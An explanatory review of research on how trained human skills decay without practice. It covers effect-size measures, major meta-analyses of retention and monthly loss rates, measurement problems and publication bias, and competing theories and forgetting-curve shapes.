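# How Fast Complex Cognitive and Procedural Skills Fade Without Practice

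## What is skill decay, and how is it measured?

Skill decay is the loss of a trained skill over a period without use or practice. Psychologists have studied it since the early 1900s. The armed forces and medicine have taken a particular interest, since both train people in skills they may then not use for months or years. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), the best-known statistical review of the subject, gives the example of military reservists, who may get formal training only once or twice a year but whom the military expects to need little refresher training when it calls them up.

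The retention interval is the time between the end of training, or the last use of a skill, and the test of what remains. If someone completes a touch-typing course and then types only with her thumbs on a phone for three years, her retention interval is three years when she returns to a keyboard. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), a doctoral dissertation at the Georgia Institute of Technology, gives the example of physicians who learn during residency to insert a breathing tube into a patient's windpipe and may then see only two patients who need one in the next five years.

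The typist and the physician can each lose both declarative knowledge and procedural skill. Declarative knowledge is knowing that something is so, which a person shows by stating or recognising it. For example, the typist can say which finger belongs to which key, and the physician can list the steps of the procedure. Procedural skill is knowing how to do something, which a person shows by doing it, such as typing a page without looking down or inserting the tube under time pressure. People usually need declarative knowledge to acquire a procedural skill, but a physician can remember the steps and still insert the tube clumsily.

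Tatel uses a narrower definition, counting a skill as procedural only if its output involves bodily movement other than speech. This excludes reciting the steps or taking a multiple-choice test. Arthur and colleagues included knowledge as well as skills, even memorising nonsense syllables. An "average rate of skill decay" can therefore describe different things depending on who calculated it, and the largest collection of data, Tatel's, is about physical skills.

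### Train, test, wait, test again

Nearly all the figures come from one kind of study. Researchers train a group of people on a task, often until they reach a set standard, and record how well they perform. The group then goes without using the skill for a period, called the retention interval, before the researchers test them again. In careful studies, the researchers score the group at the very start of training, at the end of training, and on this retention test.

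The choice of retention test affects how much skill decay a study measures. People usually score lower on recall tests, which require them to produce the right response, than on recognition tests, which only require them to pick it out. Scores also tend to be higher when the test conditions resemble those of the training, because familiar surroundings supply cues. Arthur and colleagues predicted both effects and found less apparent loss in studies that used recognition tests or kept the conditions similar. A physician who trains and is tested on the same plastic manikin may therefore appear to have retained more skill than they would show with a patient.

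### What the number d means

One study counts errors, another times the task with a stopwatch and a third uses a checklist, so researchers need a common scale. The usual one is the effect size d:

d = (average score at the retention test − average score at the end of training) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's scores spread around their average, and here it pools the spread at the two tests. A negative d means that the group got worse. (For measures where a high score is bad, such as completion time, researchers flip the sign.)

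Suppose trainees average 80 points on a 100-point checklist at the end of a course, with a standard deviation of 10. A year later, the same trainees average 70. Then d = (70 − 80) ÷ 10 = −1, a loss of one standard deviation.

If scores follow a bell curve, d converts into percentiles. An average trainee who loses one standard deviation falls from the 50th percentile to about the 16th, measured against the class as it was on the last day of the course. A trainee who started at the 90th percentile, about 1.28 standard deviations above average, would be about 0.28 above it after the same loss, or at about the 61st percentile.

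| Loss in standard deviations | Average performer falls from the 50th percentile to | Strong performer falls from the 90th percentile to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31st | 78th |
| 1 | 16th | 61st |
| 2 | 2nd | 24th |

These percentiles refer to the original group at its best. If everyone in the class has lost the same amount, each trainee keeps the same rank among classmates, so comparing them with one another would not reveal the loss.

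The value of d depends on how much people's scores differ from one another as well as on how much they forgot, so d = −1 does not mean that all of the skill, or any fixed percentage of it, has gone. The trainees in the example lost 10 of their 80 points, an eighth of the score. If the class had been more uniform, with a standard deviation of 5, the same 10-point loss would have given d = −2.

The effect size d also doesn't show whether people can still do the job. With a pass mark of 60, about 98% of the example class would have passed at the end of the course and about 84% would pass a year later. With a pass mark of 75, the share falls from about 69% to 31%. The loss in d is the same in both cases, but only the second would alarm a hospital. Pass rates, in turn, don't show how much skill people have lost. De Ruijter and colleagues, whose 2014 study Tatel cites, found that only 5% of medical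 students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after they were certified, but the other 95% may have missed the pass mark narrowly or by a lot. For this reason, Tatel had to leave out studies that reported only pass rates.

Researchers also calculate d in more than one way. Some divide by the standard deviation of the individual changes instead of the scores. When people mostly keep their rank order, their changes vary less than their scores, so this method gives a larger effect. In Tatel's simulations, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two tests, the ordinary formula gave an average of −1.07 and the alternative gave −1.62. Tatel sensibly analysed the two kinds separately. Tatel's dissertation also includes a warning that losses look too small because most studies never reported that correlation. This seems to be a mistake, because the formula Tatel recommends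 for taking the correlation into account, from Dunlap and colleagues, is algebraically equal to the ordinary d whenever the spread of scores is the same at both tests.

### Gains, half-loss and savings

Applied researchers often want to know how much of the improvement from training remains. To work this out, they need the acquisition gain, which is the improvement from before training to its end. Suppose the typist began her course at 20 words a minute, finished at 60, and types 45 three years later. She gained 40 words a minute and has lost 15 of them, or 37.5% of her gain. The half-loss time is the period without use after which half of the gain is gone. For her, it is the time her speed takes to fall to 40 words a minute.

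Tatel made this calculation with averages from many studies, comparing the predicted loss at each interval with the average gain. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the journal version of the dissertation, reports half-loss times of roughly 6.5 to 13 months, depending on whether the original researchers scored accuracy, speed or a mixture. Unlike a radioactive half-life, a half-loss time does not imply that half of what remains will be lost over the next period of the same length.

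This measure can mislead when comparing skills, because the same loss looks smaller when people start lower and gain more. A second typist who started at 40 words a minute, rose to 60 and dropped to 45 has lost as much speed as the first, but that loss is 75% of her gain. Tatel suspects that a similar effect explains the large gains on mixed measures, which came mostly from medical and dental tasks that beginners may have done very badly at first.

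Savings are the time or trials that a person saves when relearning a skill, compared with learning it the first time. If the typist originally needed 30 hours to reach 60 words a minute and needs 9 to get back there, she has saved 21 hours, or 70%. Savings can be large even when the first attempt after a break is poor. *Two case studies of very long-term retention* (Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues, 2021) reports an extreme case, in which the psychologist Richard Atkinson relearned lists of words that he had first learned for his dissertation 67 years earlier. He was not aware that they were the same words, but he relearned them considerably better in their original order than in a scrambled one. A study of one man on a verbal task can't establish a rate of decay, but it does show that some memory can survive without the person being aware of it.

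*A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition* (Arthur, Naber and colleagues, 2025) defines skill decay as a decrement in performance after a period of nonuse. Retention tests can record only performance, so a low score could mean that the memory has mostly gone or that it needs ten minutes' warming up. The first attempt is what matters for someone who has to restart a heart on the spot, while someone with a week's notice should care more about savings, the reduction in time needed to relearn the skill.

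### Putting many studies together

A single study of a couple of dozen people gives an unreliable estimate. A meta-analysis collects all the studies on a question that meet stated criteria, converts their results to a common scale such as d, and averages them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Arthur and colleagues used 189 data points from 53 articles. Tatel and a team of assistants screened 20,379 sources and kept 457, which supplied 1,352 measurements of change between the end of training and a later test. They included only studies that tested performance objectively, not just through people's own ratings of their skill, and left at least 24 hours between the two tests.

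Tatel then used meta-regression, which fits a line to results from many studies. Each result can be plotted as a dot, with months of non-use on the horizontal axis and d on the vertical axis. The slope of the line that best fits the dots is the average number of standard deviations lost per month.

The dots at one month and at twelve months mostly represent different people doing different tasks, so such a line doesn't track one group over time. If researchers who wait a year tend to study surgery and those who wait a week tend to study laboratory games, some of the slope reflects the difference between those tasks rather than the passage of time.

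### Where the measurements go wrong

Of Tatel's 1,352 retention effects, 378 (28%) were positive, meaning that people did better after the break than before it. Of these, 256 came from intervals of a week or less, when people may still have been learning at the second test. The other 122 came from longer intervals, and one would not expect a skill such as typing to improve without practice.

Some of these gains must be due to chance. Each effect in Tatel's main analysis was based on an average of about 24 people at the retention test, and a group that small will sometimes show a gain when the true loss is small. Tatel's own explanations are relearning during the test, trade-offs between speed and accuracy, and unrecorded practice. Relearning and unrecorded practice would also make losses look smaller in the studies that did find a loss, so Tatel thinks the average figures may be underestimates.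 The argument is reasonable, though nobody can say how large any underestimate is.

Relearning during a test can make skill decay look smaller than it is. A golfer returns after a long break and putts ten balls. The first misses by more than two feet, and the other nine stop within six inches of the hole. If the researchers report only the average, the golfer seems to have forgotten almost nothing. Tatel used the first trial alone wherever the data allowed, but many researchers had published only a single score for the whole test. On a continuous task, such as keeping a pointer on a moving target, people can relearn within one trial. Whether averaging is an error depends on how the score will be used. It is fair enough for a golfer, but in cardiac arrest the rescuer's first compressions may decide the patient's outcome.

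In *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024; online 2023), Phillip Ackerman and Tatel report an experiment on skill retention after a one-month delay. They used data from 150 people on four tasks: two air traffic control simulations, one more realistic than the other, and two versions of a search task that draws on perception and memory. Different ways of measuring and analysing performance biased the estimates of how much skill people had lost, especially when relearning was involved. Ackerman and Tatel recommend ways to design studies that clarify how skill decays on particular tasks, so that refresher training can be better timed.

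The second difficulty is that people can trade speed for accuracy, or the reverse. A returning surgeon who suspects she is rusty may slow down and make no more errors than before, so a test that counts only errors would miss her loss of speed. Sixteen of the 122 puzzling gains came from studies in which the other measure got worse. Across studies that reported both measures, changes in speed and accuracy correlated at only 0.16, so either one is a poor substitute for the other.

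Instructions also seem to affect measured decay. When researchers scored accuracy, it declined about 0.08 standard deviations a month faster if they had told people to be fast, or both fast and accurate, than if they had asked for accuracy alone. Tatel plausibly suggests that people balanced speed and accuracy differently at the second test. The instructions probably didn't make the skill itself fade faster.

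Accuracy is also a flawed measure because on many tasks it reaches its maximum early, while trainees are still learning, as Arthur and colleagues pointed out in 1998. Two trainees who both score 20 out of 20 may differ greatly in how well they have learned the skill. That difference appears only when they are tested again after a period without practice, and it can then be mistaken for a difference in forgetting. Identical scores also have a standard deviation of zero, so the change in scores can't be divided by it to calculate a standardized loss. When everyone had trained to the same level, Tatel had to use the standard deviation from the retention test instead.

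People may also practise the skill during the retention interval. Medical students, who are often the subjects of these studies, may have access to a simulator and use the tested skill on clinical placements. Some authors report this practice, and Tatel thinks it highly likely that others do not. A retention test also gives people some practice, so when researchers test the same people at one month and again at six, the six-month score comes from people who have had a refresher.

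Dropout is a related concern. One study in the collection had 13,176 participants at the end of training, 726 at the first retention test and 258 at the second. The statistical weighting accounts for the lower precision of smaller groups, but it cannot correct the bias that would arise if the people who came back were the ones who had kept practicing.

Tatel's dissertation ends by recommending that researchers publish results trial by trial, so that readers can see the first attempt. It also recommends telling participants how the task will be scored and analysing speed and accuracy separately. Researchers should either record any use of the skill during the interval or recruit people who are unlikely to encounter the task at all.

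For studies with two retention tests, Tatel describes a design with three groups: one tested only at the first date, one only at the second, and one at both. At the second date, the difference between the group tested twice and the group tested once is the effect of the earlier test. Few researchers have used this design.

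## How fast do trained skills fade on average?

Of the three large meta-analyses of skill decay, two include intervals of more than six months. In both, the average loss was roughly one standard deviation after six months to a year without using a skill. The estimates for shorter intervals differ considerably. Results also vary so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to any particular skill.

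### The 1998 analysis

Arthur and colleagues searched nine databases and found about 3,600 citations. They narrowed these to 172 articles by reading the abstracts, then found another 98 through reference lists and other researchers. They kept 52 of these 270 articles. Most of the rest had no real period of non-use, reported too few statistics to calculate d, or contained no original data.

The 52 articles contained 249 results, many of them from the same participants. The team averaged results that came from the same group so that no group counted twice, which left 189. They then removed 11 outliers, results so extreme that they probably came from an error or some oddity of the study. The remaining 178 results cover 8,719 participants, and 88% of these results come from laboratory studies.

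To average the results, the team weighted each study's d by its number of participants, so a study of 100 people counted ten times as much as a study of 10. A correction for sample size then moved the average from −0.97 to −0.95. A loss of that size takes an average trainee from the 50th percentile to about the 17th, measured against the group at the end of training.

This overall figure mostly reflects short breaks. Of the 178 data points, 92 come from breaks of a week or less, and only 14 from breaks of more than six months.

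| Time without use | Data points | Participants | Average d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | 45 | 0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | 3,325 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | 680 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | 766 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | 2,656 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | 302 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | 670 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | 275 | −1.27 |

The losses don't grow steadily with time. People who went one to two weeks without practice had lost more than people who went over a year, and after the first day, the loss was smallest at one to three months. People don't regain a skill by going longer without practice, so these differences must come from the different tasks and people in the studies.

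Arthur and colleagues report a correlation of −0.51 between the length of the interval and d, and they conclude that longer intervals bring more loss. But they calculated this correlation from the eight rows of the table, and it depends almost entirely on the top row, which holds the three results from the first day. Without that row, the correlation is only about −0.07. The table is good evidence that people lose skill after a day or more, but very weak evidence about how the loss grows after that. *Forgetting*, a blog post about the article, lists "Time matters" first among the findings. That is surely right, but later data support it much better than this table does.

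Results also varied widely around the averages. Among studies with intervals of one to seven days without practice, single results ran from a loss of 5.24 standard deviations to a gain of 0.82, and chance accounted for only 17% of the variation. The article gives a 95% "confidence interval" of −2.53 to 0.51 for these studies, but the label is misleading. The numbers match a calculation from the spread of true results between studies (1.96 × 0.77 on either side of the average, −1.01), so they show how much the studies differ rather than how precisely the average is known.

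The team had hoped to estimate the rate of loss by fitting a curve to the data, but dropped the plan because the intervals and effect sizes were both too skewed for the regression methods they had in mind.

### The "less than 92%" mistake

Arthur and colleagues give the loss after more than a year as −1.4 in their abstract but −1.27 in their table, where it is based on three data points. The abstract also gives the total number of data points as 189, the count before they removed outliers, so −1.4 may come from an earlier version of the analysis. Tatel repeats −1.40 in the literature review but gives −1.27 in a table later in the dissertation.

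The article's discussion section contains a more serious mistake. It states that after more than a year without practice, the average person performed at "less than 92%" of the earlier level. A reader would take this to mean that performance had fallen by only a little over 8%.

But d alone can't be converted to a percentage of earlier performance, and the 92% is almost certainly a percentile. On a bell curve, about 92% of people score higher than someone 1.4 standard deviations below the average. A d of −1.4 therefore means that after a year without use, the average participant performed worse than about 92% of the group had at the end of training. The table's figure of −1.27 gives about 90%.

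In the earlier class, which averages 80 points with a standard deviation of 10, a loss of 1.27 standard deviations is 12.7 points, so the average trainee keeps 84% of the original score. If the standard deviation were 20, the same d would mean keeping only 68%. If it were 5, the average trainee would keep 92%, and the sentence in the article would be roughly true by coincidence. In all three cases, the average trainee has dropped to about the 10th percentile of the original group. Someone who took the 92% literally could easily decide refresher training wasn't worthwhile.

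### The same analysis with physical skills only

A loss of a whole standard deviation within a week is hard to believe for a skill like typing. Tatel checked what the 1998 analysis would have shown if it had covered only skills with a physical component, by applying the old formulas to the studies in the new collection that were published up to 1998.

The re-run produced about 240 results, more than the original 178 despite the narrower definition. According to Tatel, the likely reasons are that the new search covered medical and other databases the 1998 team hadn't used, some studies contributed more than one interval or task, and Tatel recovered numbers from graphs, including by measuring error bars with a ruler. About 200 of the results measured accuracy, and the table compares them with the original averages.

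| Time without use | Original d, all skills | Re-run d, physical skills, accuracy | Data points in re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 | −0.13 | 91 |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 | −0.75 | 9 |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 | −0.66 | 14 |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 | −0.71 | 67 |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 | −0.18 | 2 |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 | −1.12 | 6 |
| More than 365 days | −1.27 | −2.51 | 7 |

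The large first-week loss nearly disappears. Tatel thinks this is because the original collection included tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables, which people have little reason to remember and probably forget within days. That seems likely to explain most of the difference, but Tatel also changed the method by scoring only the first attempt after the break where possible and analysing speed separately.

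After the first week, the re-run shows a loss of about 0.7 standard deviations, which changes little between the second week and the third month. The next row, −0.18, comes from only two data points and 61 people, too few to support any conclusion. For intervals of six months to a year, the two analyses nearly agree, at −1.03 and −1.12. Beyond a year they differ again, and the loss in the re-run is twice as large. One analysis has three data points for that interval and the other has seven, too few to tell which is more accurate.

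### Training for work

*Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (2010) is Wang's doctoral dissertation, which Wang and colleagues turned into a book chapter in 2013. The dissertation analyses 111 independent effects from 35 manuscripts, including only studies of training relevant to organisations and laboratory studies designed with organisations in mind. According to Tatel, it shares only eight articles with the 1998 analysis, so the two are nearly separate tests of the same question.

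Wang found an average loss of −0.38, well under half of the 1998 figure. A loss of that size would move an average trainee from the 50th percentile to about the 35th. For intervals of less than a day, the loss was only −0.08. For longer intervals, the average losses ranged from −0.24 to −0.84, with no clear linear relationship to the length of the interval. Tatel reports −0.71 for the longest intervals in the collection, three to six months, so the largest loss seems to have come from a shorter interval.

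But when Wang entered several variables into a regression together, the length of non-use was one of the main predictors of decay, along with how much thinking a task demands and whether it has a fixed sequence of steps. The two findings are compatible. If the studies with the longest intervals mostly tested physical tasks, and people retain those tasks well, the averages would show little extra loss at long intervals even if skill at every task kept fading. A regression can separate the effect of time from the effect of the task if there are enough studies of each kind of task at each interval, but 111 effects spread over many kinds of training may not provide enough.

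Tatel suggests that the losses were smaller than in the 1998 analysis because there were fewer artificial laboratory tasks and fewer long intervals. The choice of tasks is the better explanation, and it fits with the result Tatel got after removing tasks such as nonsense syllables from the older data. The shortage of long intervals can't explain much, because all but 14 of the data points in the 1998 analysis also came from within six months, and its average for the first week alone (−1.01) was a larger loss than any of the averages that Wang found.

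### Loss per month

Neither of these analyses gives a rate of loss. Both sort the intervals into bins of very unequal width, so a 190-day interval falls in the same bin as a 360-day one. In *Procedural skill retention and decay*, Tatel and Phillip Ackerman instead treated time as a continuous variable. They used 1,344 effects from 457 reports, slightly fewer effects than in Tatel's dissertation, and fitted separate lines for accuracy, speed and measures that mix the two.

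The average measured loss was 0.08 standard deviations a month for accuracy, and 0.06 a month for speed and for mixed measures. About a tenth of the accuracy results came from people who had, or probably had, practiced occasionally in the meantime, so these rates reflect little practice as well as none.

In the accuracy data behind the average, a third of the results came from laboratory tasks, 31% from medical and dental tasks, 25% from sports, and most of the rest from military and transport tasks. Medical and dental tasks made up over 80% of the results on mixed measures.

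A monthly rate is only part of what one needs to predict a loss. Each line also has an intercept, which is the loss it predicts at zero months. From the intercept and slope in Tatel's dissertation, the line for accuracy is:

predicted d = −0.25 − (0.078 × months without use)

The dissertation rounds the slope to 0.08, but its predictions imply 0.078. After 6 months, the monthly losses add up to 0.47, and adding the 0.25 gives a total loss of 0.72 standard deviations. The predicted loss is 1.18 after 12 months and 2.12 after 24 months. In the class that averaged 80 points with a standard deviation of 10, the average score would fall to about 73, then 68, then 59. An average trainee would drop to the 24th percentile of the original class after 6 months, the 12th after a year and the 2nd after two years.

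| | Accuracy | Speed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results in the analysis | 829 | 267 | 180 |
| Predicted d at zero months | −0.25 | −0.14 | −0.58 |
| Change in d per month (95% confidence interval) | −0.08 (−0.10 to −0.06) | −0.06 (−0.11 to −0.02) | −0.06 (−0.09 to −0.04) |
| Predicted d at 6 months | −0.72 | −0.52 | −0.96 |
| Predicted d at 12 months | −1.18 | −0.90 | −1.33 |
| Predicted d at 24 months | −2.12 | −1.66 | −2.07 |
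| Average gain from training, in d | 1.49 | 1.89 | 2.47 |

The line for accuracy is at −0.95 at nine months, close to the −1.03 that Arthur and colleagues found for intervals of six months to a year. At four days, however, it is at only −0.26, compared with their −1.01.

### Where the half-loss times come from

Tatel and Ackerman report that people lose half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed measures. For accuracy, the average gain in the dissertation was 1.49 standard deviations, so the half-loss time is the point at which the line predicts a loss of 0.745:

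half-loss time = (0.745 − 0.25) ÷ 0.078 = 6.3 months

The calculation can also be reversed to estimate the original gain. At 6.5 months the line predicts a loss of about 0.76, and doubling that gives a gain of 1.51, very close to the measured 1.49. The same method gives gains of about 1.9 for speed and 2.5 for mixed measures, which also match the dissertation. The journal article must therefore use nearly the same intercepts and gains, although its abstract includes only the monthly rates.

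Leaving out the intercept makes a big difference. Dividing half of the gain by the monthly rate gives a half-loss time of 9.6 months for accuracy, and about 20 months for mixed measures rather than the 11 months found with the intercept. On mixed measures, the line already shows nearly half of the half-loss at zero months.

Nobody measured the loss at zero months (the intercept) directly, because the shortest interval in the data is one day. People may lose some skill quickly and the rest slowly, or they may perform badly on a first attempt after any break. Tatel analyzed another 71 effects separately because they came from other statistics. These gave similar monthly rates for accuracy (0.07) and mixed measures (0.05), but intercepts close to zero. Tatel suspects that these figures were often averages over a whole retention test, during which people had begun to relearn the skill. If so,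 part of the loss at zero months comes from poor first attempts. But there were few of these effects, and the margins of error are wide.

The half-loss times are also less precise than they look. Varying only the monthly rate across its confidence interval gives half-loss times of about 5 to 8 months for accuracy, about 7 to 16 months for mixed measures, and about 7 to 40 months for speed. The range for speed is so wide because only 69 of the 267 results came from intervals of more than a month.

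Tatel found no statistically significant difference between the monthly rates at which accuracy and speed fade, and the confidence intervals overlap, so the results don't show that accuracy fades twice as fast. Much of the gap between the 6.5-month and 13-month figures is because people had gained more on speed measures to begin with and showed a smaller initial drop.

Dividing losses by gains also gives only a rough figure, because the two come from overlapping but different sets of studies (560 results for gains in accuracy, 829 for losses). A standard deviation may represent a different number of points in each calculation, since beginners often differ from one another more than trained people do. A researcher with the raw scores from a single task could avoid both problems.

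The method gives implausible results at long intervals. Tatel estimates that people lose their entire gain in accuracy after a little over 15 months. Extending the line to 24 months predicts a loss of 2.12 standard deviations, which is 0.63 more than people gained and would leave them worse at the task than before training. A person who took a course two years ago may well be bad at the skill, but there is no reason to think that the course made them worse. The line is at least plausible at the half-loss times, but the full-loss times shouldn't be taken literally.

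### Few studies wait long enough

Tatel tried to include longer intervals than earlier reviewers had, and partly succeeded. The main analysis drew on 425 sources with 493 retention intervals, of which 29 were longer than six months and 14 were longer than a year. The 1998 analysis had 14 data points beyond six months and 3 beyond a year.

However, long intervals were no more common as a share of the total, at about 6% of the intervals compared with 8% of the data points in 1998. More than a quarter of the intervals were two days or shorter. Researchers still mostly bring participants back within days or weeks because it is convenient.

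The longest interval in the fitted lines was 24 months. Tatel left out two studies with intervals of 5 and 10 years because two points so far from the others would have had a large influence on the slope. That choice is defensible, but it means that the monthly rates provide no evidence about what happens after two years, and little about the second year.

### How much the results vary

Two hospitals that each test their staff a year after the same kind of course may get different results for reasons other than chance. Meta-analyses usually measure this with I-squared, the share of the variation between results that goes beyond what chance would produce in samples of that size. By a common rule of thumb, 75% or more is substantial. After accounting for the retention interval, Tatel found an I-squared of 83% for accuracy, 73% for speed and 86% for mixed measures.

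The true results for accuracy vary around the line with a standard deviation of 0.65. This measures how far apart the results are, which I-squared can't do because it is a proportion. The line predicts a loss of 1.18 at one year. If the true results follow a bell curve, about 95% of them will lie within 1.96 × 0.65 of that, or between a loss of about 2.5 standard deviations and no loss. It would not be surprising, then, if staff at one hospital had lost nearly all their skill after a year while staff at another had lost none.

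At 0.078 a month, the 0.65 equals about eight months of decay. A skill moderately better retained than average will therefore have faded only as much after a year as the average skill has after four months.

The length of the interval without practice explained only about 14% of the true differences between results for accuracy, 5% for speed and 15% for mixed measures. Most of the intervals were short, so time would probably have explained more if researchers had spread their tests evenly over two years. Even so, a manager estimating how much skill staff have lost needs to know what the skill is and how they learned it, as well as how long they have gone without practice.

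### Signs of publication bias

If journals favor some findings over others, an average of published studies will be biased. Tatel searched for theses, conference papers and technical reports as well as journal articles, and compared published with unpublished studies. The unpublished studies showed larger average losses on accuracy (−0.53, against −0.35 in published studies) and on speed (−0.34 against −0.19), although published effects are usually expected to be larger. On mixed measures the published studies showed the larger loss (−0.83 against −0.58), but their average interval before retesting was also nearly two months longer. None of the three differences was statistically significant.

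Tatel has a sensible explanation for the unusual direction. Many of these studies evaluate a training course, and a course looks better if people remember what it taught them. Researchers and journals may therefore favour studies in which little skill was lost. If that is right, the average losses reported are too small.

On accuracy measures, however, skill declined about 0.09 standard deviations a month more slowly in the unpublished studies than in the published ones. This difference was statistically significant and as large as the average monthly loss. The unpublished studies did find a loss, but it hardly grew with time.

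Tatel concludes that publication bias probably had no substantial influence on the results. This seems fair for the average size of the loss but a little too confident for the monthly rate, which is the number most people will want to use. However, the average interval was only about a month and a half in both groups, so a few long studies could have changed the slope of either line.

Another test compares the results of small and large studies, because small studies with unwelcome results are the easiest to leave unpublished. One version of the test gave a significant result for accuracy but another did not, and neither found anything for speed or mixed measures. The significant statistic is negative, and losses are also recorded as negative numbers, so at face value it means that larger studies found larger losses. Tatel instead takes it as a possible sign that small studies exaggerate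 the loss. This literature may be somewhat biased, but nobody can yet say in which direction.

### Skills without a physical part

Tatel counted only physical skills, which ruled out tasks such as visual search and giving a presentation. This is the most important limit for anyone interested in mental work. The rates of 0.08 and 0.06 a month are for intubating patients, putting golf balls, flying simulators and similar tasks. Tests of auditing accounts or finding the error in a proof would not have qualified, though these skills may take years to learn.

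The only averages for skills of that kind come from the two older analyses. Arthur and colleagues used 178 data points, 109 of them from tasks they classed as cognitive, and found a larger average loss on these than on physical tasks. Wang also found more decay when a task demanded more thinking. Neither analysis gives a monthly rate. Together they have 14 data points for intervals of more than six months, and these cover tasks of every kind.

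## Why do unpractised skills fade, and what shape does the loss take?

The averages describe how much skill people lose, but not why. Extending them to longer breaks or to mental work requires knowing the cause, because the main explanations disagree about who is at risk and how much skill they will lose.

### Decay, interference and failed retrieval

The simplest explanation is trace decay, the idea that practice strengthens a memory trace of the correct action and the trace weakens when unused. Tatel cites the psychologist Jack Adams for applying this idea to movement. If it is right, the loss depends on how long the break lasts, not on how the person spends it. Suppose two typists give up the standard keyboard for three years, and one gardens while the other types every day on a different layout. Trace decay predicts that they will lose the same amount of skill on the standard keyboard.

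According to the interference theory, people lose a skill because they have since learned something that gets in its way. A typist who spends the time away gardening should still type fairly well on returning, while one who learned a different keyboard layout should keep reaching for the new key positions.

A third possibility is that the skill is still stored but the person can't retrieve it. If so, the right cue should bring it back, and relearning should be quick. The psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork distinguished storage strength, how well someone has learned something, from retrieval strength, how easily it comes to mind at the moment. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) warns that people who meet a high standard at the end of training may fail some months later. The Bjorks' distinction would explain this, because even barely learned material comes to mind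 easily on the last day of a course.

The evidence is consistent with both retrieval failure and a weakened memory trace. Richard Atkinson unwittingly relearned his old word lists, and people show less loss on recognition tests than on recall tests. Retrieval failure could explain both findings, but so could a trace that had weakened without vanishing, since it would also be easier to recognise than to recall, and easier to relearn than to learn from scratch.

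Interference happens, though it can be brief. *Learning and Retention* (Ritter, Baxter and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment in which Singley and Anderson changed the key commands of a text editor on the second day of practice. People became slower than they had been at the end of the first day, but they were still faster than when they started, and they had recovered by the end of the second day. Most of what they knew about the editor still applied. Here old habits disrupted new ones, which is the reverse of how interference would cause a skill to decay.

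A clean test of trace decay would need people to learn nothing during the break, which is impossible. Researchers can only vary what people do in that time.

### From facts to habits

Kim, Ritter and Koubek (2013) argue in *An Integrated Theory For Improved Skill Acquisition And Retention* that people rely on different mental mechanisms at different stages of learning, and that what they lose depends on the stage they had reached.

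At first a learner works from declarative knowledge. A new typist tells herself that F is under the left index finger, then looks for it. With practice she enters a mixed stage, where she types the common letters without thinking but still has to remember where the percentage sign is. Eventually the skill is mostly procedural. She types without thinking about the keys and might struggle to say where a given letter is.

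Ritter and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2013 paper, set out what a long break does at each stage:

- A beginner's declarative knowledge fades quickly, perhaps so far that she can't do the task at all.
- In the mixed stage, the habits survive but some of the facts go, so she makes mistakes and misses steps.
- Someone whose skill is fully procedural can still perform, as long as the task doesn't call for facts that she has forgotten.

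Kim and colleagues therefore recommend spacing out training sessions in a way that helps people turn facts into procedures.

Ritter and colleagues call procedural memory "basically immune to decay". That seems too strong, given the losses Tatel found on physical tasks. A defender of the theory could reply that inserting a breathing tube requires declarative memory of the steps as well as trained movements, and that people had forgotten the steps. This may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because its defenders can blame any loss on the declarative part of the task.

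The tests so far are small. *Predicting Learning and Retention of a Complex Task Using a Cognitive Architecture* (Tehranchi, Oury and Ritter, 2021) used data from 30 people who learned a spreadsheet task with 14 different steps. The participants did the task once a day for four days and again after a break of 6, 12 or 18 days. Their performance did not collapse after the break, which fits the theory if four sessions were enough to take them past the first stage.

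However, nobody has a good way to check that. *Predicting Learning and Retention of a Complex Task*, an earlier paper on a computer simulation of a 14-step task, found retention curves of roughly the predicted shapes. But the simulated learner entered the mixed stage on its first attempt and never fully left it, so researchers need another way to mark the boundaries between stages.

Ritter, Tehranchi and colleagues (2019), in *Testing a Complex Training Task*, tested the theory on a single student, who learned to find faults in a simulated radar with 36 components. Over four sessions, her average time per fault fell from 57.5 seconds to 10.7. After ten days off, she averaged 13.0 seconds on the first five problems, a small loss, as the theory predicts for a well-practised skill. Her average over all 20 problems was 7.9 seconds, because she kept learning during the test. The result is encouraging,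 but results from one person can't establish a general pattern.

Ritter and colleagues point out that experts return to slow reasoning from basic knowledge when they face an emergency or an unfamiliar problem. If that knowledge fades fastest, as the theory suggests, an expert who has been away for a year could handle routine cases well and still be unable to deal with an unusual one. A retention test made up of routine cases would miss this loss.

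### Three forgetting curves

A forgetting curve gives the amount that remains after each length of break. Let R be the share of the acquisition gain that a person still has after t months without practice. The three usual candidates are:

- linear: R = 1 − at
- exponential: R = e^(−kt)
- power: R = (1 + t)^(−c)

The constants a, k and c set the speed. On the linear curve, a person loses the same amount of skill every month. On the exponential curve, she loses the same fraction of whatever is left. On the power curve, that fraction shrinks with time, so the skill that remains after a year will probably fade little in the next month.

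The table sets each curve to lose 10% of the gain in the first month (a = 0.1, k = 0.105, c = 0.152).

| Months without practice | Linear | Exponential | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 70% | 73% | 81% |
| 12 | −20% | 28% | 68% |
| 36 | −260% | 2% | 58% |

At three months, a study of two dozen people could not distinguish the linear curve from the exponential one. At three years, the exponential curve predicts that almost none of the skill remains, while the power curve predicts that more than half does. Most retention studies end within weeks, so they provide little evidence about which of these forecasts is right.

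The power curve's predictions also depend on the unit of time. The formula above counts months. If it counted days and still lost 10% in the first 30, it would leave 81% after 36 months rather than 58%. Researchers can add another constant to estimate the time scale from the data, but they then need results from several widely separated intervals.

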